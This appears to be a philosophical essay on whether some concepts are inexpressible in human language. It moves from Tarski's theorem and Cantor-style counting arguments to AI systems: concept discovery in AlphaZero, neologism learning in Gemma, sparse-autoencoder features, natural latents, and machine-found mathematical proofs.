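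A richer language, such as one that can also talk about sets of numbers, can define "true sentence of arithmetic". It cannot define truth for its own sentences, but a still richer language can, and so on without end. Enos points out that each language in this series surpasses the one before it in one respect but may be poorer in others, for instance because it has fewer predicates for other subjects.

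Each language in the series lacks a term for truth in that language. Its speakers could learn one, but they would then be speaking a larger language and would lack a term for truth in that. They could learn any particular missing term, but another would always be missing. *Indefinite Extensibility in Natural Language* similarly concludes from the Grelling-Nelson paradox that natural language can always be extended and that no formal system can capture it. The paradox is about words that do not describe themselves, such as "long", which is a short word. These words are called "heterological", and we get a contradiction whether we say that "heterological" describes itself or that it does not.

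### Does the theorem limit English?

Tarski concluded that everyday language is inconsistent because it contains its own truth predicate. But in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so every English sentence would then be true. Eklund suggests a milder interpretation, on which a language is inconsistent if understanding its words disposes people to accept principles that cannot all be true. People who understand "true" are disposed to accept that "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for every other sentence, but the liar sentence shows that there must be exceptions.

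Other philosophers disagreed about whether Tarski's theorem shows that natural languages are not universal. The American logician Frederic Fitch thought philosophers needed a language in which they could discuss every language, including itself. A rule that no statement may be about all languages, for example, is itself a statement about all languages. Fitch developed systems of logic in which the liar argument fails because they do not assume that either a sentence or its negation must be true.

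Hans Herzberger argued in 1970 that no language is universal, using the idea of a *grounded* sentence. To find out whether "What Ann said is true" is true, we have to look at what Ann said. If she said that snow is white, we then look at snow, and the search ends. A sentence is grounded if every such search starting from it ends. "This sentence is true" is not grounded, because it only leads us back to itself. Now consider a sentence about all and only the grounded sentences of English, such as "Every grounded sentence of English has fewer than a million words." It leads us only to grounded sentences, from which every search ends, so it is grounded. But then it is one of the sentences it is about, so a search could return to it forever, and it is not grounded. Herzberger concluded from this contradiction that no language can express the concept of its own grounded sentences.

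Robert Martin replied in 1976 that Fitch and Herzberger could both be right. A language might be able to discuss every language without being universal in Tarski's sense, which requires it to express every concept that any language can. Martin also tried to improve Herzberger's argument, but decided that it failed when he considered the language in which it was stated. The difficulty is presumably that we have just used English to explain what a grounded sentence of English is, which resembles Putnam's complaint against Kuhn and Feyerabend. Martin found a more persuasive argument for Herzberger's conclusion, but thought the conclusion had unsettling consequences. Accepting that languages have expressive limits is one way to solve the paradoxes, and he left open whether another solution is better.

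*El concepto de lenguaje universal* ("The Concept of a Universal Language"; Martínez Fernández, 2005) shows that later solutions have had trouble avoiding such limits. The philosopher Saul Kripke treated the liar sentence as neither true nor false. But a sentence that is neither true nor false is not true, and if we can say this in the same language, the paradox returns. Kripke therefore left this sense of "not true" to a richer language, and thought that ordinary speakers do not have it until they start to philosophise about the liar. Tyler Burge thought that the meaning of "true" shifts with context, so a sentence that is not true in one context can be true in another. The paradox then returns with the sentence "This sentence is not true in any context." Burge replied that it makes no sense to talk about truth in all contexts at once. Martínez Fernández finds this unconvincing, because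 if we can recognise that some sentences are true in every context, we ought to be able to say so.

Keith Simmons nevertheless argues, in *Semantic universality* (1993), that English is universal in the relevant sense. He claims that his solution, on which "true" does not apply to certain exceptional sentences in a given context, can be stated without a richer language. The theorem shows that a language cannot have its own truth predicate, enough arithmetic and ordinary logic all at once without contradiction. Philosophers disagree about which of these English has, so the theorem does not settle whether English has a limit of this kind.

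In *I-Languages and T-sentences*, Pietroski avoids the choice by arguing that English sentences have no truth conditions, although people use them to express thoughts that are true or false. The liar sentence is then not true, and no contradiction follows. But this may only move the problem, since we would still have to explain why nobody can have a thought that is true if and only if it is not true.

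In *Truth and Meaning*, Davidson suggested that Urdu might be unable to define "true-in-Urdu". If so, an English speaker who understood Urdu would grasp a concept that she could not communicate to an Urdu speaker. An Urdu speaker who understood English would likewise grasp a concept of truth in English that English could not express, so English speakers would not be superior to Urdu speakers. Each could also learn the other's language, so neither would be completely cut off from the other's concept.

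Eklund thinks Tarski's solution has a more radical consequence. If we can express truth for one language only in a richer one, then some properties are absolutely inexpressible, including some that we appear to have concepts of. A likely candidate is truth in any language whatever. If a language could express this property, its speakers could apply it to their own sentences and the liar paradox would return. This gap would be complete, but it wouldn't show that another mind could exceed ours, because the Martians couldn't express the property either.

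A paradox may also prevent one particular person from saying something that others can say. Raclavský (2026), in *Inexpressible Propositions and Limits of Knowledge, Belief and Assertion*, discusses someone who calls herself a liar. Suppose that Ann says only "Ann is now asserting something untrue". If she succeeded in asserting this, her assertion would be true if and only if it was untrue. Raclavský concludes that her attempt fails, although Bob could use the same words about her without difficulty. A proposition can be "inexpressible" in this sense even if Ann has every concept it involves.

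### More facts than sentences

A different argument compares the number of sentences with the number of facts. Every English sentence is a finite string of letters, spaces and punctuation marks. We could list all such strings in order of length, with strings of the same length in alphabetical order, and every sentence would eventually appear. A collection that we can list in this way is *countable*. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that the real numbers, which include all numbers with endless decimals, are not countable. Given any list of real numbers between 0 and 1, we can construct another that differs from the first number in its first decimal place, from the second in its second, and so on. This new number is not on the list, so the list was incomplete.

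For every real number, there is the fact that it is a real number. There are more real numbers than English sentences, so it seems that most facts have no sentence to express them. Hofweber counts this among the arguments for ineffable facts. He considers the reply that one sentence can express different facts in different contexts, as "I'll have another one of those" does, but he doubts that this helps much with real numbers. It may help a little, because someone could point at a stick and say "that length in metres is a real number". If sticks could have any length, there would be a possible context for every positive real number. The corresponding facts would then be loosely speaker expressible by Hofweber's own definition, although hardly any of these contexts will ever occur.

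The counting argument is closely related to a paradox that the French mathematician Jules Richard found in 1905. Suppose we list all the real numbers that finite English phrases define, and use Cantor's method to construct one that is not on the list. The instructions for constructing it are themselves a finite English phrase, so the number should have been on the list. A common diagnosis is that English cannot define "definable in English", just as it cannot define "true in English".

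Katz answered the counting argument by saying that effability requires a sentence for every proposition, and so for every sentence meaning, but not for every fact. If we set ambiguity aside, there can't be more sentence meanings than sentences. Enos doubts this answer because it seems to imply that some facts about real numbers are unthinkable even in principle. It also fits badly with Katz's view that every possible thought is a proposition, since a creature with an infinite mind might think of each real number separately, and English doesn't have enough sentences to express all those thoughts.

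Enos finds a better answer in Frege's remark about thoughts that are new to human beings. People will only ever grasp countably many thoughts, so there are enough sentences for all of them. They do not need a sentence for each real number in advance if they can make one whenever somebody thinks of a new number. This answers the counting argument, but only by giving up Katz's claim about every possible thought. It shows that there are enough sentences, but not that the right one will be available.

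Hofweber answers that the argument concerns only a lack of names for objects, in this case real numbers, and he does not count that lack as a source of ineffability. We understand "is a real number", so if we had a name for a particular number, we could state the fact about it. A larger collection of objects would not strengthen the argument, because on this view each additional object adds another fact that we can express. Hofweber can therefore accept that there is a different fact for every real number and still say that everything is effable.

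This seems the right way to think about real numbers, since a person who has no name for some endless, patternless decimal is hardly missing a concept. But Martínez Fernández shows that if every set of a language's expressions counts as a property, no language can express all the properties of its own expressions. A language cannot have more predicates than expressions, and Cantor proved that any collection has more subsets than members. Martínez Fernández doubts that this matters for natural languages, because most of these sets are arbitrary collections that correspond to no genuine property, and a natural language doesn't need a name for each of them.

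A counting argument suggests that even infinite minds have limits. Many logicians treat a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. With two possible worlds there are four such propositions, and by Cantor's theorem, there are always more propositions than worlds. Now suppose that for every proposition, there is a possible world in which someone is thinking that proposition and nothing else at a certain moment. There would then be at least as many worlds as propositions, which is impossible. The philosopher David Kaplan discovered this paradox, and Raclavský thinks such paradoxes arise from a naive approach that logicians should revise. If we keep the approach, some propositions could never be anybody's only thought, however powerful the thinker.

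None of this shows that one finite mind has concepts that another lacks. Any mind that thinks by combining a finite stock of symbols into finite strings can have only countably many thoughts, so if the Martians think this way, the counting argument applies to them as much as to us. Having equally many thoughts also wouldn't show that they have the same concepts as we do. Removing "plus" from the language of the integers leaves just as many sentences, but the language can no longer define "even". To prove that the Martians have a concept we lack, someone would need an argument like the one about adding one to every integer. The argument would have to identify a change that affects something the Martians can express but nothing that we can.

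## Do AI systems have concepts that people cannot state?

AI systems may be the best place to look for a concept that people cannot express, because researchers can question an AI system, unlike Williamson's Martians, and can record every number it computes. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever argue in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that AI systems could have *alien content*, which is meaning or mental content of a kind that human languages do not express.

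### Three kinds of alien content

Cappelen and Dever imagine a community in which people are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers feed medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic records into a data-mining system. It picks out some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure as instances of one crucial factor. The factor may be a disease that nobody has named, or it may cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence", so that people would not know what sort of thing to look for.

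Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, compares the system's term for such a factor to "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's artificial colour word. Both terms are predicates, so we at least know that they classify things. Eklund thinks that some grue-like predicates might be too strange for people to learn in practice, but he counts a language as alien only if it differs from ours in structure. This distinction differs from the one between a definition gap and a complete gap, because a grue-like predicate that nobody could ever learn would create a complete gap even if it came from a language with the same structure as English.

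Cappelen and Dever also imagine a system that draws maps. Maps need not use names and predicates, or words such as "every" and "not". If the system could redesign its own methods, it might merge spatial, temporal and political relations until nobody recognised its output as maps. Its content would belong to unfamiliar *logical categories*. This resembles Hofweber's worry that we might lack a whole form of thought, as a mind without the concept "because" would lack one.

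Cappelen and Dever's last example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. They point out that its sentences could be grammatical English without having English meanings. They suggest that the sentences may have had no truth conditions, but expressed constraints on probabilities or rules for updating some record of the conversation. Eklund replies that a lack of truth conditions is not very strange in itself, since some philosophers think that "Murder is wrong" only expresses an attitude. He would find it more alien if a sentence described the world, much as "Snow is white" does, and still had no truth conditions.

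### Is it a representation, and is it alien?

It is easy to invent something that looks like an alien language, so Eklund asks whether a candidate represents anything at all and, if it does, whether it is really alien or only looks strange.

Cappelen and Dever give an example that fails the test of representation. Alex claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing. A friend objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions and takes part in no conventions. Alex replies that rocks get their meanings in a different way, from the positions of their quartz crystals. Cappelen and Dever suggest responding to Alex by asking what role content plays. They imagine an AI system that guides the global economy, and a theorist who thinks its outputs stand for probabilities of strategies in certain games. The theorist's claim is reasonable if it helps us assess how well the system guides the economy.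 Alex's claim about the crystals doesn't help us assess or explain anything.

Eklund's second question is about cases like one that the philosopher Peter Sullivan took from Ramsey, in which a creature might build sentences out of expressions that are all of one type, as if "Socrates Plato" were a sentence. Sullivan thinks such thoughts would be altogether alien to us. But Eklund points out that people could easily adopt a convention on which "Socrates Plato" means that Socrates is identical to Plato, so speakers of an alien-looking language could still be saying something familiar.

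Sentences that look familiar could also be alien in structure. The philosopher Gabe Dupre argues that people learn language with innate structures that serve only language, whereas today's AI systems use general learning methods and so are unlikely to process sentences as we do. Eklund considers whether a model's English sentences might then lack the structure that ours have. He doubts it, because a general learner could presumably learn English with the structure it actually has. But if AI systems developed their own language, he sees no reason to expect it to have a human structure.

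Eklund believes that alien languages are possible, though he finds no particular example persuasive. He asks why there shouldn't be such languages, and the arguments against them don't convince him. This is a fair reply to someone who says that alien languages are impossible, but it is not evidence that any existing system uses one.

### Does a language model have its own world?

A follower of Davidson would say that we cannot recognise a system as a speaker unless we can translate most of what it says. Cappelen and Dever reply that we might see that a system sorts things intelligently and still find that none of our categories sorts them the same way. They add that we might be unable to begin radical interpretation, because it relies on a speaker's beliefs and desires, and an AI system may have none. These replies do little to weaken Davidson's position, because he had already allowed that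 some of a speaker's predicates might have no match in our language, and he would take a lack of beliefs as a reason to deny that the system was speaking.

*On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* (Denson 2025) uses Davidson against a claim by the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi. She argues that language models produce real language by combining many elements into a unified whole, as Kant thought the mind does. But because the models do not sense anything, she thinks they put together "not the world as such but a world". For example, a model can connect the English "sea" with the Italian "mare", but it cannot connect either word with childhood summers by the Mediterranean.

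Denson agrees that language models produce real language but not that they have worlds of their own. A separate world would be another conceptual scheme, which we could make sense of only if translation failed on a large scale. Yet people understand most of what language models write, and the models are good at translating. We can recognise a model's false statement about Paris as a mistake only if we take it to be about Paris. Denson admits that nobody can translate the numbers inside a model into English, but those numbers are no more a language than the electrical and chemical activity in a brain is, so this is not a failure of translation.

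This is a good argument about what models write, but it does not establish what the numbers inside them represent. A person's brain activity isn't a language either, but she still has concepts, including some she may never have put into words. Unlike Davidson, Denson holds that we can interpret a model's sentences without supposing that it believes them. If its sentences do not express its beliefs, they are a poor guide to whatever concepts it has, so we have to examine the numbers inside it.

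### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without training on any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many close matches between human chess concepts and the program's internal representations. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that the program had and people did not.

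AlphaZero's neural network passes each chess position through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists, so that positions further along the direction have more of the concept. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered, and looked for the simplest direction on which the positions in the preferred line scored consistently higher, or consistently lower if the plan was to avoid something. They did not decide in advance what any direction would mean.

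The researchers had some evidence that AlphaZero's games contained something that human games did not. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network. In one late layer, the activations for AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, and those for the human games spanned 7,857.

The researchers first filtered the candidate directions by whether the concepts could be taught. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually chose different moves from the finished program in positions where the concept applied. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then tested the remaining directions for novelty by checking whether they could reconstruct each one more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games, and dropped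 the 27.1% that failed.

Finally, they tried to teach the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles for each. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Three of them improved from zero to five, from four to seven and from three to five, out of 12 each time. The fourth solved six out of 16 at first and seven out of 15 afterward. Overall, the grandmasters went from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

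These results are encouraging, but the study had only four participants and no comparison group that practised on unrelated puzzles. The grandmasters may just have learned to expect counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players this strong, who look for unusual ideas all the time.

Nobody told the grandmasters what any concept was, and Schut and colleagues could not fully describe the concepts themselves. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to attack a knight, provokes Black into chasing the bishop away with a pawn, and retreats. The pawn move weakens Black's king, which allows White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. This plan is easy to describe in English, but it is hard to say what it has in common with the plan in another puzzle for the same concept, where White prepares an unusual pawn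 sacrifice in front of its own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the next four.

So Schut and colleagues taught these concepts by example without stating them. If the grandmasters really learned the concepts, there was at most a definition gap. There may have been only a word gap, since a long enough description might have captured what the plans have in common. The study could not have found a complete gap, because it counted a concept as a success only if a person had learned it. The discarded 97.6% are not evidence that people could not have learned those concepts, since many of them may have been familiar already or have applied to only one position.

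### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should coin words for the concepts of AI systems. If researchers call something inside a model "sentiment", they will tend to assume it matches the human concept. A new word would remind them that it may not. Despite their title, they accept that existing words may be able to describe any machine concept. They are worried about word gaps, because without a word for a concept, the description could be very long. They compare this to having to describe a house every time you wanted to mention one.

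They also tried teaching a model new words. A language model represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers. They added a word to Gemma, one of Google's smaller models, and adjusted only that word's numbers until the model responded to it as they wanted. In one experiment they wanted more varied answers. When asked to guess a whole number from one to nine, Gemma nearly always answered five or seven, so even 100 guesses would include a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time. The guesses were much more varied when the request included the new word.

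That experiment gave the model a human concept. The researchers also tried to learn Gemma's own concept of a good answer. They had Gemma score its own answers out of five, and trained a new word on the contrast between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. The average score was 3.8 when they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in the new sense, and 3.2 when they asked for answers that were "extremely not" good. The difference is small, though Gemma gives most answers a four. They also noticed that its lowest scores often went to refusals to answer, a fact about Gemma's standards that people can state in ordinary English.

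Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, went on to ask a model what its new words meant. They trained words in a later version of Gemma for seven kinds of answer, including flattering answers, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. On average, using a new word moved Gemma's answers 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to the training examples. They then asked Gemma a series of questions about each word and had a stronger model turn the replies into a description. When they used these descriptions in place of the words, Gemma's answers moved 83% of the way on average, compared with 39% for the best single-word synonyms.

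Gemma offered "lack" as one synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer from Gemini, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to four. English speakers don't take "lack" to mean "brief", so Hewitt and colleagues call it a machine-only synonym.

Hewitt and colleagues checked only whether a description has the same effect on the model as the word it describes, so their test is less strict than the one Deal used to catch approximate translations in Nez Perce. Their description of the word for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters and to avoid complete sentences. This description was even more effective than the word itself, but it does not mean "give a wrong answer". Similarly, "lack" affects the length of Gemma's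 answers but does not mean "brief". A model's description of a concept can therefore pass the test and still mislead people about the concept.

The hardest concept the researchers tried was an answer to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a given reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when asked with a new word, and 28% of the time when given five examples instead. People can state this concept, but they probably could not tell by reading which of two answers fits it. By contrast, the grandmasters learned to apply the chess concepts, but nobody could state them fully. In the experiments with new words, though, the researchers had chosen nearly all the concepts, so the results do not show that Gemma had any concept that people lacked.

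### Features without good descriptions

Researchers have also looked inside language models for concepts that nobody chose in advance. Their main tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a large set of directions, called *features*, using only a few at a time. According to *DECODE* (2026), an autoencoder typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, far too many to inspect by hand. As *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains, researchers therefore have a language model read passages in which a feature is active and describe the feature. They score the description by how well a model can use it to predict where else the feature will be active.

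If people could not describe many of a model's features, that might be a sign of alien content. But some writers define features in a way that excludes such cases. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), for example, takes features to be activation patterns "that can be interpreted". By this definition, there are no uninterpretable features, whatever is happening inside the model.

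A description of a feature may also fail to distinguish it from other features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalyses 722 features that people had labelled in two small language models. It finds that 82.1% of them share a label with at least one other feature, and that 101 are labelled "plural nouns". The usual scores do not detect this, because a description can predict where one feature is active even if it fits a hundred others equally well.

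Each of the 101 features may pick out a slightly different class of plural nouns, and English may have no short phrase for the differences. Those would be word gaps or definition gaps. But there may also be nothing to describe. *DECODE* discusses pairs of features that split a subject between them for no discernible reason, such as two that respond to different mathematical terms. If the split is an accident of how the autoencoder learned, the two features do not represent two concepts under Eklund's test of representation.

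One test is to train several autoencoders on the same model from different random starting points and see which features recur. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that stable features, those that recur, get better descriptions than unstable ones. Among features with good descriptions, 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features mention a "substring", or fragment of text, compared with 11.3% for stable ones. The word "phrase" appears in 4.1% of the descriptions of unstable features and 32.0% of those of stable ones. The features that are hardest to describe therefore tend to be the least likely to recur, which suggests that many of them are by-products of the method and not concepts beyond our grasp. But *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, notes that a feature's recurrence does not show that its description is correct.

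Other researchers are trying to get better descriptions from the models themselves. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) insert a feature into a model's activations and train the model's later layers to describe it. The trained model can then describe features that were not in its training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a method that uses two adapted copies of a model. One copy turns an activation into a text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the text must contain enough information to identify the activation. But a text can identify an activation without explaining it, just as a telephone number identifies a person without describing her. For example, the two copies might both use a word like "lack" in a way that no human reader would guess.

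We can always describe exactly when a feature is active, because a neural network only does arithmetic and we can write down the calculation that produces the feature's value from the text. The calculation is far too long for anyone to take in, though each step is easy to state. But we can't learn from it what the feature represents, just as we couldn't learn what someone was thinking about from a complete description of her neurons. So when researchers find a feature with no good description, they have detected something, but they have not shown that it is a concept, let alone that there is a complete gap.

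### Borrowing a machine's word

Suppose researchers become convinced that a system has a concept they cannot describe. They could introduce a word for it, such as "gloobish". Cappelen and Dever distinguish two meanings the word might have. It might mean "having whatever feature the system picks out when its red light flashes". The researchers can easily define it this way, in words they already understand, but they learn nothing about what the system picks out. Or it might mean the very property that the system picks out, as the villagers' borrowed "red" might mean what the visitor means by it.

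Cappelen and Dever think we want the second result, but they are not sure we can get it. People borrow meanings by deferring to speakers who know more, and perhaps nobody can defer to a system that knows nothing. Even if the researchers could, they would still not grasp the concept. A word that only repeats the machine's classification would let them record that classification and ask further questions about it, but not think with the concept.

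They also suggest *bridging*, which means finding a human concept that does a similar job to the alien one. "I am in pain" does not mean the same as "Ouch!", since it reports pain instead of expressing it, but it would serve as a bridge for someone who could only make reports. Bridging might matter for safety. If an AI system has no concept of harm, we cannot simply give it a rule against harming people, but we could look for a concept in the system that depends on facts about human flourishing and plays a similar role. That concept would not be a translation of ours, and the two might apply differently in cases nobody had tested.

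### When translation is guaranteed

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about when one mind's concepts must be available to another. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each explains the connection between *X*₁ and *X*₂ with a *latent variable*, which they infer rather than observe. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses.

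Suppose, for example, that *X*₁ is the first 500 rolls of a die with an unknown bias, and *X*₂ is the next 500. If there are many sixes in the first set, we should expect many in the second. The bias fully explains this connection, because for someone who already knows the bias, the first set contains no further information about the second. Wentworth and Lorell call this property *mediation*. In symbols, a latent variable Λ mediates if

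P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ).

They assume that Alice's and Bob's variables both mediate. The bias also has a property they call *redundancy*, because anyone can work it out, at least approximately, from either set of rolls alone. A variable that both mediates and is redundant is a *natural latent*. They prove that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable is a natural latent.

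To see why a natural latent is enough, suppose Alice thinks about the die's bias, while Bob thinks only about its shape and how its weight is distributed. Each set of rolls reveals the bias, so the two sets share information about it. Bob's variable accounts for everything they share, so it must determine the bias too. To see why a natural latent is also necessary, suppose Bob's variable is instead the complete record of the first set. This variable mediates between the sets, because once Bob has the record, he can learn nothing more about the first set from the second. Alice's variable is a function of his only if the first set alone determines it. Bob could also have used the record of the second set, so the second set alone must determine Alice's variable too.

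The theorem also holds approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The same side usually wins both times, and they show that the coin's bias almost settles which side won the first time, leaving at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty. (An ordinary coin flip has one bit.)

Now let Alice be an AI system and Bob a human scientist. If the system's concept is a natural latent, and the scientist predicts and explains the same observations equally well, then the scientist's concepts determine the system's concept. If human language can also express the function that connects them, the language has at worst a word gap. This result does not cover the cases that worry Cappelen and Dever. Their data-mining system is useful because it predicts deaths *better* than people do, but the result assumes that both predict equally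 well. Natural latents also do not always exist. Even when the scientist's concepts do determine the system's, the connection might be too complicated for anyone to find.

Translation may still be possible when the theorem's conditions fail, so the theorem can identify concepts that are safe to rely on but not concepts that are beyond us. Suppose Alice's variable for a container of gas combines its temperature with the direction in which one molecule on the left is moving. The right half of the gas gives no information about that molecule, so Alice's variable is not a natural latent, and Bob may have nothing that determines it. But people can understand her variable from the description just given.

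### Do different minds converge?

Wentworth and Lorell think that many kinds of mind will tend to use natural latents, because these variables summarise what one part of the world reveals about another without unnecessary detail. They cite a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues as evidence that modern neural networks largely converge on the same internal representations. More recent work suggests the same. Meng and colleagues found that, with a small adapter, their method could also describe features from other language models. The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) reports that researchers can connect different models through a shared representation space without changing the models.

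Even if AI systems resemble one another, they may not resemble us. Gemma and Gemini both treat "lack" as a request for brevity, but people do not. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim doubt that larger models will automatically come to share our concepts. They point out that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response, for reasons no human reader can follow. They expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people.

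When language models have concepts like ours, they may simply have learned them from human writing. AlphaZero is better evidence of convergence, because it developed representations that match many human chess concepts without seeing a human game. But people invented chess, and they gave AlphaZero the pieces and the rules. A system that had to form its own categories for weather or the causes of disease might end up with concepts much less like ours.

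## Can people check what they cannot state or understand?

Anyone who can multiply can check that 8,633 is 89 times 97 without knowing how anyone found the two factors. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that online encryption relies on the factors of a very large number being hard to find but easy to check. Someone who multiplies the factors also sees why the answer is right, but other tests can convince a person that a claim is true without showing her why.

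### Telling two graphs apart

In mathematics, a *graph* is a set of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are the same if we can turn one into the other by moving its dots around while the lines stay attached. Suppose a Martian says that two graphs with 100 dots each are different. If they were the same, she could prove it by showing which dot matches which. Proving that they are different is harder, because she would have to show that none of the roughly 10¹⁵⁸ ways to match the dots works.

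In the 1980s the computer scientists Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a test that avoids this. You secretly toss a coin to choose one of the graphs, draw a copy with the dots shuffled at random, and ask the Martian which graph you copied. If the graphs are different, the copy matches only one of them, and a clever enough Martian will always answer correctly. If they are the same, the copy is equally likely to have come from either, so however clever she is, she can only guess, with a one in two chance of being right. A false claim that the graphs are different passes *n* rounds with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is less than one in a million for 20 rounds.

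You never learn how the Martian tells the graphs apart, and she may be using a concept that no human could grasp. But you have to understand what she is claiming, and why a shuffled copy wouldn't reveal which graph it came from if the two were the same. You also have to hide the coin from her, since a Martian who could see it would pass every round even if the graphs were the same.

The villagers who see only blue could test their visitor in a similar way. One villager shows her two berries that look alike to him, puts them behind his back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. He then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If she is right 20 times running, she can almost certainly tell the berries apart, which is a claim he could already state in his own language. But he has not confirmed that one berry is red, since she may be going by some tiny difference in shape.

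Computer scientists later showed that a longer exchange of questions and answers can settle much harder claims, including who would win certain board games with perfect play. The person asking the questions does not have to examine every possible game or understand the winner's strategy.

### Proofs that machines found

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 families of mathematical problems. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A *unique game* is a puzzle in which we colour objects from a fixed list of colours. Each rule links two objects, so that the colour of either determines the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find, because we can try each colour on one object and let the rules determine the rest. Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes very hard if the best colouring breaks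 a few rules. With enough colours, it is then hard even to tell a puzzle in which some colouring obeys 99% of the rules from one in which no colouring obeys more than 1%. A fast way to tell them apart would also give fast solutions to a huge range of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

The proof came with a certificate from Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. But the next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood more than a few of the new proofs, if any. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent years trying to prove the conjecture. She told him that the proof used "some alien craziness", a new code (a way of representing information) unlike the ones researchers in the field already knew.

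The code is strange, but it is not alien in Cappelen and Dever's sense. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, a survey that relied on AI readings of the manuscripts, describes it in ordinary algebra. It uses strings of zeros and ones, which we add digit by digit, with 1 + 1 = 0. A rule *C* turns each long string *x* into a short one, and for certain strings *k*, adding *k* to *x* just adds *k* to the result:

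*C*(*x* + *k*) = *C*(*x*) + *k*.

The proof then adds a random string *a*, the "noise", chosen so that *C*(*x* + *a*) nearly always equals *C*(*x*). But simple tests that only add up some of a string's digits can detect the noise, and any large enough family of such tests does so at least one time in eight. These two properties let the proof use a theorem that Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra had already published.

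Mathematicians had no word for this code, but they could define it in terms they already had, so there was only a word gap. The same is true of any new concept in a proof that Lean accepts, as long as the proof adds no axioms of its own, because the proof's author has to define each new term using older ones. Such a proof therefore can't be an example of a complete gap. The model may have used a concept that people lack to find the code, but that concept would not appear in the proof.

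Xie examined 38 of the 372 families and found that the arguments often applied established methods in new settings. Xie identified no new foundational theory comparable to the most ambitious human ones. These judgements of novelty are provisional, and the models learned their mathematics from human writing, so this is weak evidence about what a more independent mind would produce.

### How long understanding takes

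People understood some machine-found proofs much sooner than others. In December, Anthropic published a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the *invariant subspace problem*. When a globe spins, its axis stays where it is, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. In a Hilbert space, lengths and angles behave much as they do in ordinary space, but there can be infinitely many dimensions. The problem is whether every well-behaved linear transformation of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space leaves some subspace in place, apart from the zero point and the whole space.

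Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) describes how Claude constructed a transformation with no invariant subspace. The construction starts with transformations of finite spaces that send everything to zero if repeated often enough. It then builds larger and larger ones, using small disturbances to link copies of the same block, and takes the limit. The proof assumes that the result has an invariant subspace and derives a contradiction. Claude borrowed part of the construction from an OpenAI proof about a more modest question. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument before publishing it. Within days, the mathematician Terence Tao went through it line by line in a video. *Le « Mozart des maths » a tenté une expérience* (Lausson, 2026) reports that he accepted the proof but was wary of relying on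 computer verification.

Mathematicians have also simplified proofs that were hard to follow. The Komlós conjecture is that, for any number of vectors of length at most one, we can choose a plus or minus sign for each so that no coordinate of their sum exceeds a fixed constant. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) recounts that an AI research agent found a technical proof with a constant of about 7.5. Afonso Bandeira then showed that much of the proof's machinery was unnecessary, and Karingula and Lovett found a more elementary proof. In November, Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues published a faster way to find the shortest network that connects a set of points. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas and that they had verified the argument before simplifying it.

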